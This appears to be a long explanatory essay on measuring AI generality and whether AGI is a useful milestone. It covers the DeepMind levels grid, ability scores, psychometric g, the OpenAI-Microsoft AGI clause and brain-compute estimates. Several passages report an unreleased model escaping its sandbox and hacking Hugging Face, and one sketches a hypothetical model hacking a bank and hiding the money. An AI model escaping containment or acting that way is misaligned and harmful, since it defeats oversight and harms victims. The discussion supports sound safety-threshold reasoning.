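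## The view that generality is a matter of degree and can be measured

Some researchers prefer to ask how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them, whereas both sides of the debate over whether chatbots are generally intelligent usually treat it as a yes-or-no question. On these researchers' view, a chatbot has a profile of strengths and weaknesses, as a person does, and "AGI" is at most a threshold that someone chooses. Anyone measuring the profile has to choose which abilities to test, find suitable people to compare the machine with, and decide how to judge a system that is excellent at nine abilities and very poor at a tenth.

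### A grid of breadth and performance

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sorted AI systems on a grid. It has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks and learn new skills. The rows are levels of performance. The group, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, filled it in like this:

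| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
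| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

Above the lowest level, a system is compared only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English prose is judged against that of fluent writers. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the best chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks. They therefore classed these chatbots as "Emerging AGI".

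Much of the argument about whether AGI has arrived is over which row of this grid counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues matched Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to the Emerging row, several older definitions to Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter to Virtuoso, three levels above Emerging.

But Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks or set the share of them that a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but below 100%, since people also fail some tasks. Their placement of ChatGPT was therefore an informed judgement, and nobody can calculate where GPT-6 Astra belongs until someone makes those choices.

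Later placements have the same weakness. In *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay that discusses GPT-5.4, the writer Benjamin Todd reports that the 2025 update of the paper still put the best systems at Emerging, and he agreed. He thought models were worse than almost all people at running anything for more than a couple of days, dealing with someone trying to cheat them, and learning from experience over more than about a week. All of his examples predate Astra. Forrester, a consultancy, calls Astra "competent" AGI, but on its own four-stage scale, where the word means effective within a specific domain under close supervision. That is a far lower standard than DeepMind's, which requires matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, so Astra could meet Forrester's standard and still be Emerging on DeepMind's grid.

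The grid is also crude about breadth for something meant to replace a yes-or-no question, with five main levels for performance but only two for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, they objected to presenting generality as something a system either has or lacks. Their version can distinguish a model that handles most office work from one that can also compose music and mediate a dispute, whereas the original puts both in the same column.

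### Ten abilities and one score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did choose the tasks they used to compare a system with a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Most modern intelligence tests follow this theory. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted such tests for machines, weighted ten abilities equally, and defined a score of 100% as AGI.

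| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
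| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result. The tests require a system to do things like recall the plot of a film from last weekend or keep applying a correction a user made days ago. GPT-5 could reason about a long document during a conversation but kept almost nothing afterward. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and call it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

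A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability tested, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than having a college degree. Many educated adults would therefore score below 100%, so a score of 57% doesn't mean "57% of a person". The score also depends partly on the grader's judgement, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. Having no fixed questions makes the test harder to train for, but it also makes a gap of a few points between two models hard to interpret. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, if developers gave it suitable software, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also suspected that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because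 some abilities are hard to test.

Researchers disagree about whether the software around a model should count when its generality is measured. Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by putting a great deal of text in front of it or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these fixes "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up to the grid from Google DeepMind, propose testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit that this is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. The choice of software can change scores a lot. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, with a standard harness and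 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning. Testing the whole system seems right for judging whether today's chatbots are generally intelligent, since that is what people use. But a workaround should count only for what it achieves. A model that searches its notes might recall a client's address perfectly without getting any better at the client's work.

### How the choice of average changes the answer

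Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is

(9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81%.

Its geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is

(90⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%.

An arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, so the system looks close to AGI, whereas a geometric mean falls to zero if the system fails completely at any one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues used the arithmetic mean but also warned that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

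Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to avoid choosing one average. He used a family of means with a setting, p, that controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, 0 the geometric mean, and −1 the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses most. He then averaged the results from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-5's score fell from 58% on the arithmetic mean (he used a slightly different total) to 24% on the combined measure, and GPT-4's fell from 27% to 7%. Fourati cites as some support that 24% is close to GPT-5's score on a hard reasoning benchmark, but this is weak support because percentages on two unrelated scales can easily agree by accident.

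The stricter averages also have a practical defect. A geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth and got 16% for GPT-5. If he had used 1% instead, the result would have been about 39%. In the example above, raising memory from 0% to 1% lifts the geometric mean from 0% to 57%, and raising it from 1% to 10% adds only another 15 points. The result therefore depends mostly on whether a very bad memory is slightly better than none, which a rough test can't establish.

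Neither average is correct for every purpose. The arithmetic mean describes a system's usefulness fairly well for someone who wants help with many short jobs, because it matters little if the system forgets each one afterwards. But a system employed as a colleague for a year needs to remember, and skill in other areas, such as calculus, can't make up for a score of zero on memory.

A generality score also depends on how abilities are weighted. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six broad abilities found in one standard version of the human list, including touch, smell and bodily movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and moving. A system with no body but perfect scores on everything else would get 100%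 for generality if bodily skills were left out, and 50% if they made up half the score.

### The general factor in people and in models

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense, to mean a single factor, *g*, that influences performance on many mental tests. Charles Spearman proposed this factor in 1904 to explain why people who did well on one test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Researchers can extract *g* by giving many people the same set of tests, calculating the correlation between each pair of tests, and finding the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between people. This combination, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

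A simple case shows where such percentages come from. If there are K tests, and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If every pair of four tests has a correlation of 0.9, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 2.7) / 4, or about 92%, of the variation in scores. If the four tests are unrelated, it accounts for 25%, because each test contributes a quarter of the variation and none of it overlaps.

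In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute applied this method to LLMs, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though he could find only 42% of the possible scores. For the 19 models with results on all five of his core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. An earlier study of 591 models, by Ilić and Gignac, found 66%. A model that was better than other models at mathematics was usually better at coding and general knowledge too.

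Krakauer also tracked this pattern over time on four benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% over the following six months, then to 64% after September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. He suggests that models had started to specialise, with some better at long searches for a solution and others at recalling facts.

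This decline may not be real. The last group contained only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Even with random, unrelated scores for four models on four benchmarks, the first component would typically account for around 60% of the variation. Correlations can also weaken simply because benchmarks have become too easy. Once nearly every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are small and partly due to luck.

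The high figures for earlier models should also be interpreted with care. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will rise together across several years of releases. Shoe size and spelling ability are similarly correlated among children aged five to fifteen, because both increase with age. Comparing the 90% with the 40–60% for people is also misleading, because human test batteries usually contain more tests. If the correlation between every pair of tests is 0.43, the first component accounts for 57% of the variation in a set of four tests but only 48% in a set of twelve.

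Krakauer concludes that in strictly psychometric terms, AI models do exhibit general intelligence. But *g*, the general factor, describes how scores vary across a group, not how able any member is. A hundred weak chatbots could have a very strong general factor if the slightly stronger ones were better at everything. Researchers can use *g* to judge when a single number is a fair summary of ability. Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. If models are specialising, a scale like this will describe them less and less well.

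### Lists of tasks

Another way to test for breadth is to name very different tasks and count how many a machine can do. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", tell a joke and have a fight. A later proposal, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was to send a machine into a stranger's house to make a pot of coffee.

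Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, turned their list into a bet. AI would have to:

1. follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists;
2. do the same with a new novel;
3. write short biographies and obituaries without making things up;
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
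7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%.

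Marcus took the tasks from two earlier essays, one about AGI and the other about machines that match the most accomplished people. This explains Forrester's complaint about superintelligence. To reach the threshold of eight, AI must complete at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9, which almost no one can do. If AI fell short, that would therefore be poor evidence that machines lack the breadth of an ordinary educated adult.

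The terms of the bet refer to "AI systems", which seems to allow different systems to do different tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* records a narrower forecast by Marcus that no *single* system would manage more than four of the ten by the end of 2025. Requiring a single system to do the tasks is the better test of whether any one system is general.

Developers can aim their systems at any published list. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026), a prominent AI researcher and teacher, proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which keeps the task secret. A judge designs several days of work for either an AI or a skilled professional, who has a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.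 Ng expects most people would agree that a real AGI could do this. He would be pleased if every current system failed, because he thinks inflated claims could create an investment bubble.

Ng's test covers learning on the job and sustained work, which short exams mostly miss. But each trial covers only one job, and he doesn't say how many trials a system must pass. A system that could do 80% of all remote jobs would pass one randomly chosen trial 80% of the time, but would pass ten in a row only about 11% of the time. The number of trials therefore determines how many gaps a system may have and still count as general, as the choice of average does in the ten-ability score.

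After the claims of September 2026, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed. These ranged from Turing's game to the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the other tests, and the Society had only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and the Lovelace Test. It concluded that there was no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

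The spread from 41.4% to 97.6% fits the idea of an uneven profile, but it doesn't show that Astra is more than twice as good at mathematics as at automation. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, and a score of 41.4% could be above or below what a skilled person would get. Burnell and colleagues propose putting all the results on one scale by giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The profile would then show what percentage of those people the system beats at each of ten faculties, such as reasoning, attention and social cognition. They say that a system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample, but far fewer than half of adults would themselves be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would be. Human abilities are correlated, so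 the real figure would be higher, but still well below half.

### Whether human abilities are the right ones to measure

The main objection to these schemes is that psychologists developed the categories by studying people. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's worry about bar exams applies to these tests too. A program of a few lines can recite a list of digits backwards perfectly without any of the other abilities that tend to go with this in people. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers would have to check whether such tests suit machines before using them. The categories may also divide machine abilities in the wrong places. A slow person often struggles to keep up at work, but a slow program can run on faster chips or as a thousand copies, so 10% of the total seems a lot to give to speed.

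*AI Evaluation* (2014) had already discussed using the human list to organise tests of machines. One advantage of the list is that nobody drew it up to reach a verdict about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the ten-ability score some credit for this, but objects that the score's creators still had to decide how to adapt the tests, weight them and add them up. Those decisions can matter more than the theory, as the averages above show.

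Burnell and colleagues concede that some human abilities may not matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack. They reply that they measure what a system can accomplish and make no claim about how. This is a good reply if the aim is to find out whether a machine can do what people do. A company that wants an AI to replace an accountant needs to know whether it will remember last month's instructions, however its memory works. The reply is weaker if the aim is to measure intelligence in general, including kinds very unlike ours, because a low score might only mean that the machine isn't much like a person.

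In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality without using human categories or assuming that there is such a thing as intelligence behind the scores. They define generality as average performance over the whole range of tasks that matter, though someone still has to decide which tasks those are. They also look at how success changes with difficulty. If two systems each solve 70% of problems, but one fails only the hardest while the other fails easy and hard ones alike, the first is more predictable, and they count it as more general. However, their formula also gives a system that solves only very easy problems a higher generality than one that solves everything up to a much harder level, so it is useful mainly for comparing systems of similar ability.

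Researchers could settle part of this dispute by experiment. If the human categories suit machines, a model's profile should predict where it will fail on tasks outside the test. A model with a low score for memory storage, for example, should do much worse on a month-long project than on thirty separate one-day jobs of the same difficulty. If it does equally well on both, either the test misses an ability the model has, or machines rely less on that kind of memory than people do.

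## The view that AGI is not a useful milestone

Some critics think that even if researchers agreed on a test of generality and a chatbot passed it, nobody would need to do anything differently. Others think the word "AGI" would still help the people selling AI more than anyone trying to understand it. These critics have different reasons for not treating AGI as the question that matters, so an answer to one may not address the others.

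### A threshold without sudden effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest argument for this view in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They were responding to the release of o3, an OpenAI model that several commentators had called a kind of AGI. They say companies pursue AGI much as the Manhattan Project pursued the atomic bomb. A bomb is a good milestone, they say, because nobody can doubt that it has gone off and its effects are immediate. They argue that AGI has neither property.

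They argue that a technology raises economic output only after firms have built products around it, retrained their staff and reorganised. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3% and was remarkable for how long it lasted. They apply the same reasoning to national security. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and a lead of a few months matters little if the benefits take decades to spread.

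On the dangers of AI, they distinguish a system's capability, which is how well it solves the tasks people set it, from its power, which is its ability to change the world. A model might be able to design a drug trial, but it can't run one unless somebody gives it money, patients and a laboratory. So they think people can keep even a very capable system under control by limiting what it is allowed to do.

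The economic evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") reports a European Central Bank survey which found that companies making heavy use of AI were more likely than others to add staff. Another figure in the article fits less well: employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave a useful agent for booking travel as an example of a missing product. Siegler was still complaining on the day Astra launched that his computer couldn't get his mother home from the airport.

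The argument about danger is weaker. Productivity rises slowly because millions of firms have to change, but a single user or machine may be enough to cause serious damage. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then slowed parts of its research and delayed a major training run, according to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Nobody had decided to give the model that power. A better sandbox might have held it, but more capable models need better sandboxes, so capability and power are harder to separate than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

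They also ask why, if AGI is so momentous, its arrival isn't obvious. Huxiu's article starts from the same thought but concludes that no machine has reached AGI, because people would have stopped arguing about it if one had. Both assume that people recognise momentous developments promptly, which Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms gives reasons to doubt.

The one exception Narayanan and Kapoor allow is an intelligence explosion, which might have abrupt effects. They want early-warning systems for it, but they point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI while being nowhere near such an explosion, or the reverse.

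### The people who benefit from the term

Hanna and Bender focus on what the promise of AGI allows people to do. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has said we needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also say such promises helped motivate Stargate, a huge data-centre programme, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They suggest asking anyone who talks about AGI which social or political problems they want to paper over.

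OpenAI used the term "AGI" to sell things, and its head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", according to Fortune (2025). But a term that helps to sell a product can also be accurate, as "fireproof" is for some safes. Relying on AGI to fix the climate is reckless if AGI is far away and less so if it is near, so the case against Schmidt depends partly on what the machines can do. Hanna and Bender say a chatbot is proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words, but people who think AGI has arrived dispute that factual claim. Hanna and Bender's demand for accountability does not depend on who is right, since a legislature can ask who is paying for a data centre however capable its software is.

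Sam Altman's remark that AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term" sounds like the same criticism, but he heads OpenAI, which did much of the marketing. He also called the term "very poorly defined", according to Information Age. In an earlier interview he had suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", as Windows Central put it. Yet about a week before Astra's launch, Time reported him as saying that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI and would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was 80% of the way there. Huxiu counts three answers from three OpenAI leaders within ten days, including Brockman's. Chen's is the oddest, because measuring progress as a percentage requires a defined endpoint.

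### Scores without an agreed thing to measure

Rebecca Johnson thinks no construct of AGI is stable enough for a test to measure. A construct is what psychologists call the thing a test is supposed to measure, and a test has construct validity if there is good reason to read its scores as measuring that thing. A driving test does reasonably well, because the construct is safe driving and researchers can check whether people who pass have fewer crashes. Johnson told Information Age that a high score on an AI benchmark shows that a system is good at the benchmark, but can't by itself show that it has entered "a fundamentally different category of intelligence". ARC Prize, which runs one of the tests Brockman boasted about, called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

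Johnson concludes that Astra isn't AGI, but her argument shows only that nobody can judge whether it is. A construct can also become stable through measurement. People built useful thermometers long before physicists could explain what temperature was, partly because different thermometers mostly gave the same result about which of two baths was hotter. Krakauer found that AI benchmarks, too, largely ranked models in the same order, at least until late 2024. Consistent rankings help people compare models, but a claim that AGI has arrived also requires a threshold. Rankings don't establish one, just as ranking baths by temperature doesn't establish how hot a bath must be to count as hot.

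Other researchers want to change the question. In August 2026 José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five colleagues published a policy article in *Science*, "The next Turing tests". They object to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from one of the authors' research centres, lists what they would look at instead:

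- **Diversity:** whether a system's particular mix of strengths and weaknesses suits the role it is to fill.
- **Partnership:** whether working with AI makes people more capable over the long term, or leaves them dependent and less skilled.
- **Systemicity:** whether a particular use of AI is good for society overall, including people who never use it.

A patient and accurate algebra tutor might do well on diversity but badly on partnership, if its pupils later did worse than others when working alone. A school would learn more from that result than from hearing that the tutor was AGI. But the answers could take years, and people will disagree about what is good for society at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. These questions are also little help in judging an unreleased model, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

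The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists. At a Cambridge conference reported in King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence*, she said that there are only trade-offs, and that current AI is good at achieving a set goal but lacks the play and curiosity through which children explore. Models tend to improve at many benchmarks together, but this is weak evidence against her view, because nearly all benchmarks test how well a model achieves a set goal and so would not measure the trade-off she describes.

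### The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on what AGI meant. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI offered to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The idea was that AGI would be too important for investors to own. The arrangement also gave OpenAI a bargaining advantage, because OpenAI alone decided when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

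The companies changed the terms several times:

| Terms | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published structure, 2023 | OpenAI's non-profit board | Microsoft's licences would not have covered AGI |
| October 2025 agreement | OpenAI, with an independent expert panel to verify the claim | Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but kept a licence to models and products through 2032 |
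| April 2026 agreement | Nobody | Nothing: OpenAI shares revenue through 2030, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 |

VentureBeat quoted the 2023 terms from OpenAI's website, and the later ones come from OpenAI's announcements (2025, 2026). In between, according to documents that The Information reported on, OpenAI would have achieved AGI under an undisclosed 2023 agreement only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. That condition might be possible to check, but it doesn't measure intelligence, since a sufficiently popular drug could earn as much.

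As late as February 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It says payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean the clause was no longer in force. The Decoder reported the same, and Brockman later confirmed it.

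Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. This history counts against that claim, because a declaration could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, although the effect would have come from the contract and not from the machine. On the larger question of whether AGI is a useful milestone, the history supports the sceptics, since two companies with strong reasons to get the definition right ended up preferring dates. Brockman's announcement came just over four months later. Huxiu reasonably declines to infer a motive from this timing, since the companies could have had many commercial reasons for dropping the clause.

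### The charge of moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse doubters of changing the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. There are documented cases of something like this.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. In a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he wrote that a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hofstadter had changed his mind in 1996, when the machine won a single game, and said he now realised that chess didn't require thought. An essay in Time said that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot, though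 it accepted that no human could beat Kasparov without significant intelligence.

Fluent conversation has also lost standing as a sign of machine intelligence. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took Turing's proposal as a definition of the aim of AI and a "strong criterion" for it, though they never thought of running actual tests. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes a passage about HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which says that a machine is thinking "by any sensible definition of the word" if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. When *Communications of the ACM* asked about LLMs, Marcus accepted that they arguably pass the test but still called them imitators, and Sarah Dillon of Cambridge said they show that the test is irrelevant.

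ARC Prize may be a newer example of moving the goalposts, but the case is less clear. It had expected that machines would still play unfamiliar games inefficiently even after learning to win them. According to Huxiu, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize still didn't call it AGI. That result makes ARC Prize's prediction wrong, but ARC Prize moved the goalposts only if it had earlier said that such a result would be enough to count as AGI.

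The usual reply to the charge is that the feat turned out not to require the ability it was supposed to indicate. This is plainly right for chess. Davis notes that Deep Blue couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Hofstadter had thought a system without general intelligence would almost never become champion, and then he saw one on its way to doing so. He was right to treat chess as much weaker evidence of general intelligence afterwards.

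This reply needs independent evidence that the machine lacks the ability, and *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) explains what evidence is good enough. McDermott thought Deep Blue was unintelligent because it was so narrow that it couldn't even discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular argument that it only searched "blindly". He said that any real explanation of intelligence, even in brains, has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. Dillon dismisses LLMs as "just sequence prediction machines", which is the kind of argument McDermott rejected. Chatbots do much better than Deep Blue by McDermott's own standard of breadth, since they can discuss a chess game and then move on to poetry, much as Hofstadter imagined. Anyone who wants to discount chatbots' success at conversation should therefore point to things they can't do.

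### Why some decisions still need a threshold

The best answer to all these critics is that people often have to decide before they have a satisfactory concept. Election officials need a rule about who may vote, and a fixed age works better than arguing about each voter's judgement, even though the choice of eighteen is arbitrary. Forecasters also need a workable rule. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a Metaculus question that defines parity between humans and machines by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A machine could indeed pass those exams and be of little use. But if two forecasters' predictions differ by ten years, they will never find out which was right unless the question has some condition that a third person can check.

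OpenAI and Microsoft could put dates in their contract because they mainly needed to know when payments and licences would end. A safety plan can't rely on dates, because a date doesn't show whether a model can break out of its sandbox. A laboratory needs to decide in advance which test results would make it tighten security or stop a training run. Otherwise it will make that decision after something has gone wrong, as OpenAI did in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's early-warning system needs a threshold too, since someone has to choose how much AI must be speeding up AI research to trigger a warning. There is already something to measure, since an OpenAI researcher quoted by Siegler says Astra was the first model the company released for which earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training.

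None of these thresholds has to be called AGI. A laboratory could have one for hacking and another for automating research, each with its own consequences, which would give the critics much of what they want. But a model might stay just below every threshold and still be dangerous because it can combine its abilities. For example, it might find a flaw in a bank's software, talk an employee into ignoring the alarm and then hide the money. A safety plan would therefore need some measure of how broadly capable the model is, as well as a limit for each skill.

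## What matching the brain's computing power does and does not show

Computing power is a convenient basis for a threshold because a developer knows roughly how much a model will use before training begins. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s measures how many of these a computer performs each second. Moravec and Kurzweil instead based their thresholds on the human brain, so they had to estimate how fast it computes, which nobody can measure directly.

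### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina because he knew how to make a computer do a similar job. Besides detecting light, the retina picks out edges and movement, and about a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain. Robot-vision programs did much the same, so Moravec could work out how much computing the retina's job would take:

1. The retina reports on a million patches of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
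2. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ instructions a second in all. This is 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so it should need about 10⁵ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The answer depends heavily on the choice to scale by volume in step 3. In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. His 1998 paper lists 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons with those figures would give 10¹².

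Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody knows the real fraction. A third or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check could have revealed only a very large error.

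Moravec's figure allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He assumed that an efficient program could do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time without simulating each one. This may be true of the retina but not of the parts of the brain we use to plan a holiday or follow an argument. For this reason, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives retina-based estimates little weight. He adds that newer models of retinal neurons suggest higher numbers than Moravec's.

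### Counting signals between neurons

One can also estimate the brain's computing power by counting the signals that neurons send each other across junctions called synapses. Kurzweil allowed for 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and assumed that each connection could carry 200 signals a second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ signals a second in total. His estimates from particular brain regions, including the retina, were 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and he adopted 10¹⁶ as a cautious round figure.

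Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought neurons fire much less often than Kurzweil's calculation assumes, partly because firing takes energy. By one estimate he cites, an average of 1.8 signals per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. He settled on 0.1 to 1 signal a second at each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total.

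If a signal only adds to the receiving neuron's running total, a computer can imitate it with one FLOP. Carlsmith's range goes up to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which allows about 100 FLOP per signal at the highest count of signals per second, in case learning and the timing of signals need more. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

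Some estimates are much higher. Dettmers (2015) disputed Kurzweil's figure and arrived at about 10²¹ by counting computations that may happen inside neurons, especially in the branches that receive signals.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What it assumes about neurons and synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | A program can replace groups of about 1,000 neurons, at 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron |
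| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | About 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying up to 200 signals a second |
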